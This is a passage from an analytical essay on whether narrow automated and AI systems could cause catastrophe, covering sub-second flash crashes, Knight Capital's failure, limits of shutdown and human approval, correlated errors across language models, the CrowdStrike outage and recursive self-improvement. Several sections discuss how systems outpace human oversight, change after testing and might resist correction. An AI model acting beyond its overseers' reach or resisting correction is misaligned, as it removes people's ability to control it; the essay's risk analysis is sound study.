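Some market events are over before even an alert person could respond. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argued that at these speeds markets enter an "all-machine phase" with many extreme events that last less than a second. An earlier version of the work, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), reports 18,520 cases between 2006 and 2011 in which a US share price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds.

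For comparison, the researchers used estimates that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that in many activities people need at least a second to notice something and act on it. The sizes of price moves that took more than a second fitted a power law, a distribution common in financial data in which very large moves are rare but not negligible. The fit broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or upward spikes shorter than about 950. They took this as the point at which human traders can no longer influence the price.

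Their explanation is that very fast programs have to be simple. In their model, N traders choose among 2^(m+1) distinct strategies that respond to the last m price movements. Fast programs use little price history, so m is small and there are fewer strategies than traders. Many traders then follow the same strategy without meaning to, and buy or sell together. Typical price swings grow in proportion to N when strategies are scarce, but only in proportion to about the square root of N when they are plentiful. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that other explanations might fit the data and that deciding between them could require knowing who made each trade.

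In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) examined 5,140 sudden price crashes and spikes from four volatile months and attributed 68% of them to intermarket sweep orders. These orders let a trader buy or sell immediately on one exchange even when another is showing a better price. The trader must also send orders to trade at the best price on each of the other exchanges, but US rules protect only those best prices. The rest of a large order can therefore run through worse and worse prices on one exchange while better ones remain available elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues had argued that a rule applying only to crashes could not be the cause, because crashes and spikes were about equally common. That argument does not rule out sweep orders, which can push prices in either direction.

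Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, found 5,529 mini flash crashes in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single large order that a human trader could have placed moved the price by at least 0.5%. They concluded that their results did not support the view that machines alone caused the crashes. Their evidence is limited because the data recorded time only to the nearest second, and an order that a person could have placed may still have come from a program.

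In the most recent study, *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) link extreme price moves to moments when few orders are waiting on the market, often because traders have just cancelled theirs, so that an ordinary order can move the price a long way. They counted 526 events in 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in a similar set in 2021, though 444 of the 2021 events occurred in one stock on one day, during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet on falling prices had to buy shares back.

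These studies all concern what starts the events. The cause makes little difference to the premise about response time, because nobody can intervene in an event that lasts half a second, even if a person set it off. The dispute over the cause does weaken the further claim that fast machines interacting with one another create a new kind of danger.

A UK government review, *Quantifying instabilities risks in subsecond algorithmic trading*, argues that a person with a big enough stop button could in principle halt a crash lasting minutes or even a few seconds, but not one lasting less than a second. Knight's staff had 45 minutes, so having time to press a button is clearly not enough to prevent damage.

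### Why not switch it off?

People can usually switch off a system that is causing harm. This is a stronger objection to the argument about narrow systems than to the argument about power-seeking, because a narrow system will not resist shutdown. But shutdown limits the damage only if four conditions hold early enough: someone has noticed the harm, someone has the authority to stop the system, a working switch exists, and stopping would do less harm than continuing.

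Knight noticed the problem within minutes of the market opening. Its technology staff had less clear authority to act, because nobody had told them when to disconnect the router. Employees in that position have a reason to spend another ten minutes looking for the cause, since that looks careful, while halting trading over a false alarm causes a visible loss. Knight did have an off switch, because it could disconnect its own router. Robert Morris could not shut down his program in 1988 once it had copied itself onto thousands of other people's computers.

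The condition about cost is the hardest to meet. Knight's router carried at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so disconnecting it would have interrupted the business of customers whose orders were unrelated to the fault. The person deciding must weigh an immediate, certain loss against a harm they do not yet understand. If they bear that loss while the harm falls mostly on others, they will wait longer than they should.

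An organisation can prepare for all of this by writing down in advance who may stop the system and at what point, practising the shutdown, and keeping a slower system ready to take over. For a single firm that has done so, the objection seems to me right, and with such preparation Knight might have escaped with a modest loss. But the argument is about systems on which civilisation depends, such as those that run payments or a power grid. The objection is weaker for these because stopping them is itself an emergency.

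### Asking a person first

Another option is to require a person's approval for every action. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015), a US defence think tank, describes three arrangements. A person is "in the loop" if the machine waits for approval, "on the loop" if it acts without waiting but the person can intervene, and "out of the loop" if the person cannot intervene. The response-time problem arises in the last two, because the machine does not wait.

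Requiring human approval avoids the problem but slows the system down. Knight would have needed about 7,400 people working without a break to give each of its 4 million trades five seconds of attention within 45 minutes. It could easily have asked someone to approve the 212 customer orders instead, but this would not have helped, because the orders were genuine and any sensible person would have approved them. The fault came later, in what the router did with the orders, and approval only protects against errors that people can see when they give it.

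Human operators also need time to check a machine's decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that US law guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. With less than a few seconds, according to the paper, the operator can end up merely rubber-stamping the decision. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but it is hardly enough to check where a target's identification came from. The proposal also lets commanders waive the rule and exempts defensive systems that must act at once. The exemption is understandable, since a defence that waits may fail, but it removes the pause in the cases where machines are fastest.

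### Brakes that work at machine speed

If people are too slow to stop a system, an automatic brake can do it. The brake measures some quantity and halts the system when that quantity crosses a limit. Exchanges use such brakes to pause trading after a large price move. This can cut the response time to a fraction of a second, because people have decided in advance when to stop.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second, and a connected limit could have kept the loss very small.

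It also had working safeguards that did not cover this failure. One blocked orders priced more than 9.5% from the best available price, but it did not apply to orders that, like the 212, arrived before the market opened and were meant for its opening auction. Another automatically shut down certain strategies in one trading group when they passed a limit on profits and losses.

The year before, a trading desk had kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million on the resulting quotes. Knight restricted the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after each trade and added an item to a checklist. The SEC said these changes addressed only "the exact problem at hand", and none of them changed the router.

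Designers therefore don't need to foresee the cause of a failure for a brake to stop it, but they do need to guess correctly which quantity will go wrong and how far it can safely go. A limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the test-data fault, Power Peg and any other fault that built up large positions. A rule comparing the number of shares in orders entering the router with the number in orders leaving it would also have stopped them.

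Brakes miss harm to anything that nobody measures, such as the power company's neglected maintenance, and harm that builds up slowly below the limit. A limit low enough to catch slow harm will often halt a healthy system, and its operators will be tempted to raise the limit or turn it off. A brake also needs a safe state to switch to, which is easy for an order router and much harder for software controlling an aircraft in flight.

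### Slow effects and lasting ones

The strongest objection is that fast computation does not speed up physical processes. Concrete takes days to set however quickly a program designs the building, and laboratory work also has slow steps. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on how general AI could become dangerous, sets aside scenarios that depend on inventions such as advanced nanotechnology, partly because they may run into physical limits. It still counts fast reactions as an important advantage, but adds that a powerful AI sent back to seventeenth-century London might be able to do very little.

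I think this reply succeeds, and it narrows the argument considerably. A machine's speed creates the danger only where its actions take effect electronically, as trades, messages and commands to networked equipment do. Physical harm can still happen before people respond if they are slow to notice it, as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory was, but better information could solve that problem. Better information would not have enabled anyone to stop a price crash that lasted half a second.

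Electronic harm is also often easy to undo. After the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, exchanges cancelled some of the trades. Braun and colleagues studied much smaller events. About a quarter of these had almost completely reversed after a single trade, but about 30% had recovered less than a fifth of the price change even after 100 trades.

However, the effects of a price change can remain after the change is reversed. Golub and colleagues report that when BATS, then the third-largest US electronic exchange, began selling its own shares to the public in March 2012, the price fell from $15.25 to $0.0002 within a second and a half. The company withdrew the shares from trading that day. Knight's losses were permanent, but much of the money went to other traders who got better prices because of its mistake.

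For a civilisational threat, permanence matters more than speed. A fault that wipes out a day's trades in a second is less serious than one that takes a month to destroy something nobody can replace. This weakens the argument from speed, because the harms that computers can do fastest tend to be changes to records, which people can restore from good copies, while deaths and physical destruction usually take longer. Harm can be both fast and permanent when an electronic command sets off a physical effect that nobody can undo, as in Wiener's nuclear example, or when the harm keeps spreading after the system that started it has stopped.

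## Many copies that fail in the same way

Scale matters separately from speed, because it determines whether the errors of many systems cancel out or add up. Knight's router was extremely fast, but it was one program at one firm. A slow system can be in use everywhere. If a language model gives the wrong dose for a common medicine, a million people may get the same wrong answer, even though each of them has plenty of time to check it.

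A developer can train a model once and then use it to serve millions of people or run it as thousands of agents, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) adopts the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to a model's reach and to harm "propagated at scale across the value chain" but does not mention speed. After reviewing 86 academic documents, the paper concludes that such risks usually build up gradually.

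Copies of the same system can fail at the same time for the same reason, which is called correlated failure. This can make failures harder to handle even if their average number stays the same. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a scheduling program that fails on one day in a thousand. If the programs fail independently, about one hospital a day has a problem, and its neighbours can take its patients. If the programs are copies that all fail on the same day, the hospitals run normally for 999 days and then all have a problem at once. The average is still one failure a day, but no hospital can take another's patients.

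### Why adding copies stops helping

Suppose N systems estimate the same quantity. Each system's error averages zero and has variance s² (the average squared error). The errors of any two systems have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The average error of the group then has this variance:

(1/N²)[Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] = s²[(1 − r)/N + r]

The term containing N shrinks as the group grows, but the final r does not. The table gives the variance as a multiple of s².

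| Number of systems | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.370 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.307 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.301 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 systems to 1,000 lowers the variance by less than a fifth. Even at a correlation of 0.01, which few people would notice, 1,000 systems have eleven times the variance of 1,000 independent ones. By the same formula, N systems with correlation r have the same variance as N/[1 + (N − 1)r] independent ones, a number that can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.3, 1,000 systems are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones.

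The formula assumes that errors average zero, but copies of one model can share a bias, which averaging does not remove. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams of 30 copies of a small model made rough numerical estimates. Averaging a team's answers typically cut the error by about 2%, but would have cut it by 74–79% if the copies' errors had been unbiased and independent. The random differences between the copies were close to independent, but on each question the copies shared the model's typical error.

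### Algorithmic monoculture

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin every field planted with the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) argued that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its ranking. A firm can rank the candidates itself, making mistakes that are independent of the other firm's, or it can use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms.

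They prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own evaluators and that both firms will choose, even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it. The firm that hires second has to take the next name on the list the first firm used, so it inherits the list's mistakes. A separate ranking would give it another chance to spot a good candidate whom the list placed too low. The effect disappears if the algorithm is close to perfect, because both firms then get the best people available.

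The loss here is in quality and is probably limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a bound on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that a shared algorithm can combine many different ones, and can then match or beat a market in which every firm uses its own. The older worry about a sudden shock matters more as a threat to civilisation, and how serious it is depends on how often different AI systems fail together.

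### How often AI systems err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

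Models might fail together simply because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) tested this. Garg and Raghavan had each co-written one of the earlier papers it questions or builds on. Once the researchers adjusted for difficulty, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by every model would be counted as difficulty instead of correlation. They found almost no correlation when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, but it reappeared when they added other companies' models for comparison. They concluded that the HELM data could not settle the matter. In the Hugging Face data, some correlation remained and was related to the models' origins.

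Two other 2026 studies measured difficulty without relying on the models under test. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and the study used their disagreement to measure difficulty. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently, and difficulty explained only 7% of that gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

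Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues also tested three Gemini models and five smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Using the open-weight models' results to adjust for difficulty barely changed the correlation among the leading models on this test. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how far runs of a single model err together. These studies used different tasks, so the rows below are only roughly comparable.

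| Systems | Correlation | Equivalent number of independent systems | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 | *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| Three leading models from three companies | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Six leading and five open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 | Hossain and colleagues |

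*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a still higher average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The measure inflates this number. Each error is the forecast minus the actual outcome, so two models that always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

### Where the correlation comes from

None of these studies measures how much of the correlation comes from each of shared developers, data and design. A regression by Kim and colleagues comes closest. Sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to how often two models agreed on wrong answers in the Hugging Face data, and 2 points on HELM. Sharing a base architecture, which they knew only for the Hugging Face models, added about 8. An average pair that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, compared with 42% across all pairs. On these figures,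 roughly nine-tenths of the agreement above chance would remain if no two models shared a company or an architecture. The regression's features together explain 34–62% of the differences in agreement between pairs, but that is not a share of the correlation itself.

Training data may account for much of the remainder, because developers all train on large parts of the public internet, but the regression did not include it. Spiro suggests overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes, but does not separate their effects. Preference optimisation, which tunes a model towards answers people prefer, is another possible cause, and the title of one of the papers above names it as such. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models this way, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. They also found that leading models from different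 companies were about as correlated (0.42) as models from the same company (0.40).

### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-documented case of copies failing together was an accident with ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, a routine update to Falcon, CrowdStrike's program for detecting cyberattacks, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Falcon runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, so a fault in it can crash the whole machine.

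CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that help it recognise new kinds of attack. The Hacker News (2024) traces the crash to an update that involved 21 inputs, more than Falcon's code supplied. Falcon then tried to read memory outside its proper area, which crashed Windows. Many machines restarted and crashed repeatedly. CrowdStrike's program for checking such files before release had a fault of its own and passed the file.

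CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* describes how the damage done in those 78 minutes took television stations off the air, disrupted air travel and forced hospitals to cancel appointments.

Recovery took far longer, because people had to repair affected machines by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. This was close to a full recovery, since CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) notes that the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week. A common estimate puts the financial damage at more than 10 billion dollars,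 roughly a thousandth of the loss that Bostrom and Cirkovic count as a global catastrophe. The outage shows how many machines one flaw can disable at once, but society recovered in days.

### Does competition supply enough variety?

Under 1% of all Windows devices crashed, according to a Microsoft count reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Rival security products kept running, so variety arguably limited the damage. But the machines that crashed included some at hospitals and airlines. Market share is a poor guide to how much of a society one supplier can disable, because far more people depend on some customers than on others.

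Competition protects people against a faulty file from one supplier, because a rival's update is unlikely to contain the same mistake. It protects them less against errors of judgement that rival models share. Competition may even reduce variety, because customers tend to want the most accurate models, whose errors are the most alike.

A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how much variety among models can help. Each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of the same applicants. If every firm uses the same model, 75% of applicants get no interview. If the firms use different models, about 20% get none, compared with 0.3% if the firms chose independently at random. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates, so the simulation does not show that all of them were rejected because of shared errors.

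People can get more variety by deliberately choosing systems that differ. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three programs written by AI agents cut average failures from about 387 to 131, but it warns that having different vendors is weak evidence that systems will fail independently. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and smaller open-weight ones had a correlation of only 0.07. But the smaller models were much less accurate, and a vote among the three leading models from different companies was right more often than a vote among the mixed group of eleven (93.3% against 91.5%). Models can be equally accurate and still disagree on individual cases, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that standard training often fails to produce such models unless developers take deliberate steps.

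The objection therefore holds when a fault is confined to one supplier's product and important users have an alternative ready, but not when the best models share the error.

### Can one fix reach every copy?

A developer who can send a flaw to every copy can usually send a correction by the same route. This is a good reply to the worry about scale when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can restore the previous version and every user gets it with their next request.

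CrowdStrike had this kind of control and used it within 78 minutes. According to TechTarget, this was too late for many customers, whose machines had already installed the file and crashed. A central fix works only on copies that are still running and connected to the developer. It may never reach a downloaded open-weight model, and it cannot undo what a copy has already done, such as giving someone the wrong dose.

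Developers can limit the damage by sending each update to a few users first. If CrowdStrike had started with a random 1% of the machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. This precaution works for flaws that show up quickly, but it would not catch one that lies dormant for years, as Knight's did.

Someone also has to notice the flaw, and correlated errors make that harder when people use AI models to check other AI models. In Kohli's study, the nine models were right only 91% of the time when they all agreed, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A developer who took such agreement as confirmation would see no reason to send out a fix, however quickly he could do so.

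## Self-improvement inside a single domain

Testers who declare a system safe and developers who send a fix to every copy both assume that the system won't change after it is examined. Self-improvement undermines this assumption. It can happen through at least four kinds of loop, which work so differently that rapid progress in one is weak evidence about the others.

### Four loops

In self-play, a system plays against copies of itself and learns from the results. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used this method in 2017 to train AlphaZero, which was given the rules of chess, shogi and Go and began by making random moves. Its opponent improved as it did, so the two stayed evenly matched. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. The rules determined who won each game, so nobody had to judge the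 moves. AlphaZero improved only its play and could not change its learning procedure, which people had written.

Another loop searches for better algorithms. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, keeps a population of candidate programs for solving a problem. A language model alters some of the better ones, an evaluator scores the results, and the search continues from the new population. The programs may have nothing to do with AI, so the process is self-improving only when AlphaEvolve improves something it runs on, such as Google's Gemini language models. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had made one heavily used routine in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and had sped up a version of FlashAttention, a routine common in language models, by up to 32.5%. According to Google Cloud,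 a better way of scheduling tasks also recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. AlphaEvolve has since worked on circuit designs for Google's next AI chips, according to daily.dev.

A system can also rewrite its own code. A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaced the proof with tests on programming tasks. Each of its agents consists of a language model and the code that lets the model use tools, and the agents edit that code. The system tests each new agent and keeps an archive from which later versions can branch off. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents could not change how the system maintained the archive or chose which agents to modify next.

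AI can speed up the research that produces its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Staff still choose most of the goals and decide which results to trust.

| Loop | What improves | What scores it | Where people enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Skill at a game | The rules of the game | They write the rules and the learning procedure |
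| Algorithm search | A program for a stated problem | An evaluator, usually from the user | They state the problem and supply a first program |
| Rewriting one's own code | The software around a language model | Programming tasks | They choose the tasks and design the search |
| Research on a successor | The next AI model | Benchmarks, experiments and staff judgement | They set directions and review the work |

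People define success in all four loops, which is hard outside games. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards until the search led to valid solutions. A loop that improves faster will also run into the flaws in its score sooner. AlphaEvolve's users could correct such flaws between experiments, before anything important depended on the results.

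### How fast a loop can run

A common model of such loops is the equation dA/dt = kA^p. Here A is the system's ability, dA/dt is how fast that ability rises, k sets the overall pace, and p measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. If p is 1, doubling the ability doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. If p is less than 1, the system still improves, but its percentage growth slows down. If p is greater than 1, percentage growth speeds up and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. When ability starts at 1 and p is not 1, the solution is:

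A(t) = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p))

In some domains, a system can run out of improvements to make. Multiplying the right-hand side of the original equation by (1 − A/M) adds a ceiling M, so improvement slows to zero as A approaches M. The table uses k = 1 per year, and the last column uses M = 10.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 1.5, ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 | 2.90 |
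| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 | 5.25 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 | 7.52 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite | 8.00 |

After one year, the system with p = 1.5 is less than twice as able as the one with p = 0.5, but after 1.9 years it is about a hundred times as able. The ceiling is also hard to anticipate. In the last column, the yearly gain keeps rising until ability reaches 6, which takes more than a year and a half, so someone measuring progress before then would see only acceleration.

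No real system becomes infinitely able. One reason, given in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is that each round of self-improvement takes time, which the paper calls the generation time. Suppose the system with p = 1.5 and no ceiling can upgrade itself only every six months, at the rate set by its ability at the start of each period. Its ability then rises from 1 to 1.5, 2.42, 4.30 and, after two years, 8.76. Such growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

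The narrow argument depends on how much the system changes between human checks, and does not require infinite growth. That change depends on how long each round of improvement takes and how much the system gains from it. AlphaZero went from random moves to beating the best chess programs in less than a working day.

### Measurements from 2026

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these gains depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that they do not represent real-world training speed-ups.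 The comparison between models is more informative because it shows that Claude got much better at one step of the self-improvement loop, though it does not show how much that step speeds up the arrival of the next model.

Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and prompted various models to propose an alternative. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But when Anthropic selected 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

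In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated the strength of the whole loop. They asked when AI ability would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition for this depends on the product of three elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

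(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to better algorithms) > 1

They put the return to research at about 1 and the response of ability to better algorithms at about 6.5. The response of research effort must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so a model one point higher on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

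One estimate puts the actual productivity gain at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

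On these figures, p is below 1 and the loop does not sustain itself, but the estimate is rough. Staff probably overstated their gain, which would make the loop even weaker. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point has been rising. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

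*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the idea of a reproduction number from epidemiology. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than enough further improvement to offset the growing difficulty of research. The speed of progress alone does not show whether a system has crossed this threshold. In the paper's model, a system can cross it before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold if research is very productive for other reasons.

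These measurements all concern general models and the companies that build them. Skill at trading or protein design does not help a trading or protein-design system find better ways to train AI. Such a system can learn from the results of its own work, as AlphaZero did, but it can then improve no faster than those results arrive.

### Diminishing returns

Improvements may become harder to find as a system uses up the easy ones. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gives this as one of five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will soon become vastly more intelligent than people. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one by the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept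 up its pace only by spending far more on it. Thorstad argues that using AI systems as researchers would not remove the problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject being studied.

He also points to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest does not change, the whole process is only ten times faster. AlphaEvolve, for example, made a routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. This implies that the routine took up about a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%.

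Diminishing returns do not by themselves rule out acceleration, as Forethought explains with a model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find. Now suppose AI systems do the research and A measures how efficiently they use computers. With a fixed stock of computers C, the amount of AI labour is CA. Putting CA in place of L gives:

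dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the exponent on A is 0.5 with a fixed human workforce but 1.2 with AI researchers. With AI researchers, growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. The return to research in the previous calculation corresponds to λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, almost exactly the threshold for acceleration. Real research also needs computers for experiments, which more AI labour does not supply.

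Thorstad also argues that ability grows much more slowly than the resources used to improve it. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear increases in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, as Forethought points out. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of ability. A tenfold improvement in the odds, from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1, raises the chance of winning only from 91% to 99%. Whether such a gain is dangerous depends on what the system does with the extra wins.

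I think Thorstad's objection is strong against the claim he attacks, which requires rapid growth to continue until machines exceed people in general intelligence by several orders of magnitude. The argument about narrow systems requires much less growth. He accepts that falling research productivity may not seriously hinder "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and a single jump could make a system's tests out of date.

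### Does a narrow domain run out?

Performance in a narrow domain often has a ceiling. Nobody can improve on perfect play at noughts and crosses. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a routine that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, so its speed can at most double. They expect AI progress to come partly in "growth spurts" that end when the improvable part of a system is no longer the bottleneck. If a job has two steps that take an hour each, and AI can speed up only one of them, the job will always take at least an hour.

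Supporters of the narrow argument can reply that the system only needs to outperform the people who defend the domain, which it could do without reaching its performance ceiling, even if that ceiling isn't high. Chess programs beat the world's best players while still far from perfect play, so the ceiling didn't protect those players.

Software security is probably the best current test of this reply. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in its first weeks of use, and that the bottleneck in defence shifted from finding flaws to patching them. This supports the reply, because people could not patch the flaws as fast as the model found them. However, sceptics cited by Epoch AI note that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of security tests and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. The search that found the ten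 thousand flaws was also defensive. An advantage over defenders makes harm possible, but something still has to cause the damage.

The reply also assumes a contest, but many narrow systems have no opponent. For example, nobody defends the power lines against the power company's scheduling system. The closest to a defender is the manager who reviews the schedule. Outpacing him means doing the damage before he corrects it, so the reply again relies on the premise about response time. In domains that are contests, such as chess, winning may harm nobody.

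The ceiling objection therefore does not defeat the argument, but answering it makes the argument depend more on speed and on what people have connected the system to. Self-improvement still matters in a contest because a system that keeps learning may find another weakness after someone repairs the one it relied on, whereas a fixed system would stop being dangerous.

### Can a self-improving system stay narrow?

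Redesigning an AI system takes programming, experimental design and judgement about results. A system that can do all this arguably has strong abilities in more than one domain. If so, the argument's premises that the system is narrow and that it improves itself conflict. Turchin and Denkenberger's classification similarly treats self-improvement as the step beyond narrow AI.

Recent systems give the objection some support. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both rely on general language models. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit even the procedure they use to modify themselves, and reports performance gains across domains. Anthropic expects that a system able to automate AI research would have skills that transfer to the rest of science.

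If the objection is right, the danger comes from a general system with a narrow objective. The claims about flawed targets, speed and scale still hold, and self-improvement could go much further than in a game. But the argument loses its distinctive claim, that narrow ability is enough, and the assurance that the system will not resist correction. Most of what remains is an argument people already make about general AI.

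A self-improving system can stay narrow if it uses a fixed learning procedure that people wrote, as AlphaZero did. Some trading agents that learn continuously also work this way. The argument can then keep its claim that the threat comes from a narrow system, but the system can improve only as far as its procedure, score and domain allow, which makes runaway acceleration unlikely. It might still become far better than any person at its task, perhaps within hours, while pursuing the same flawed target.

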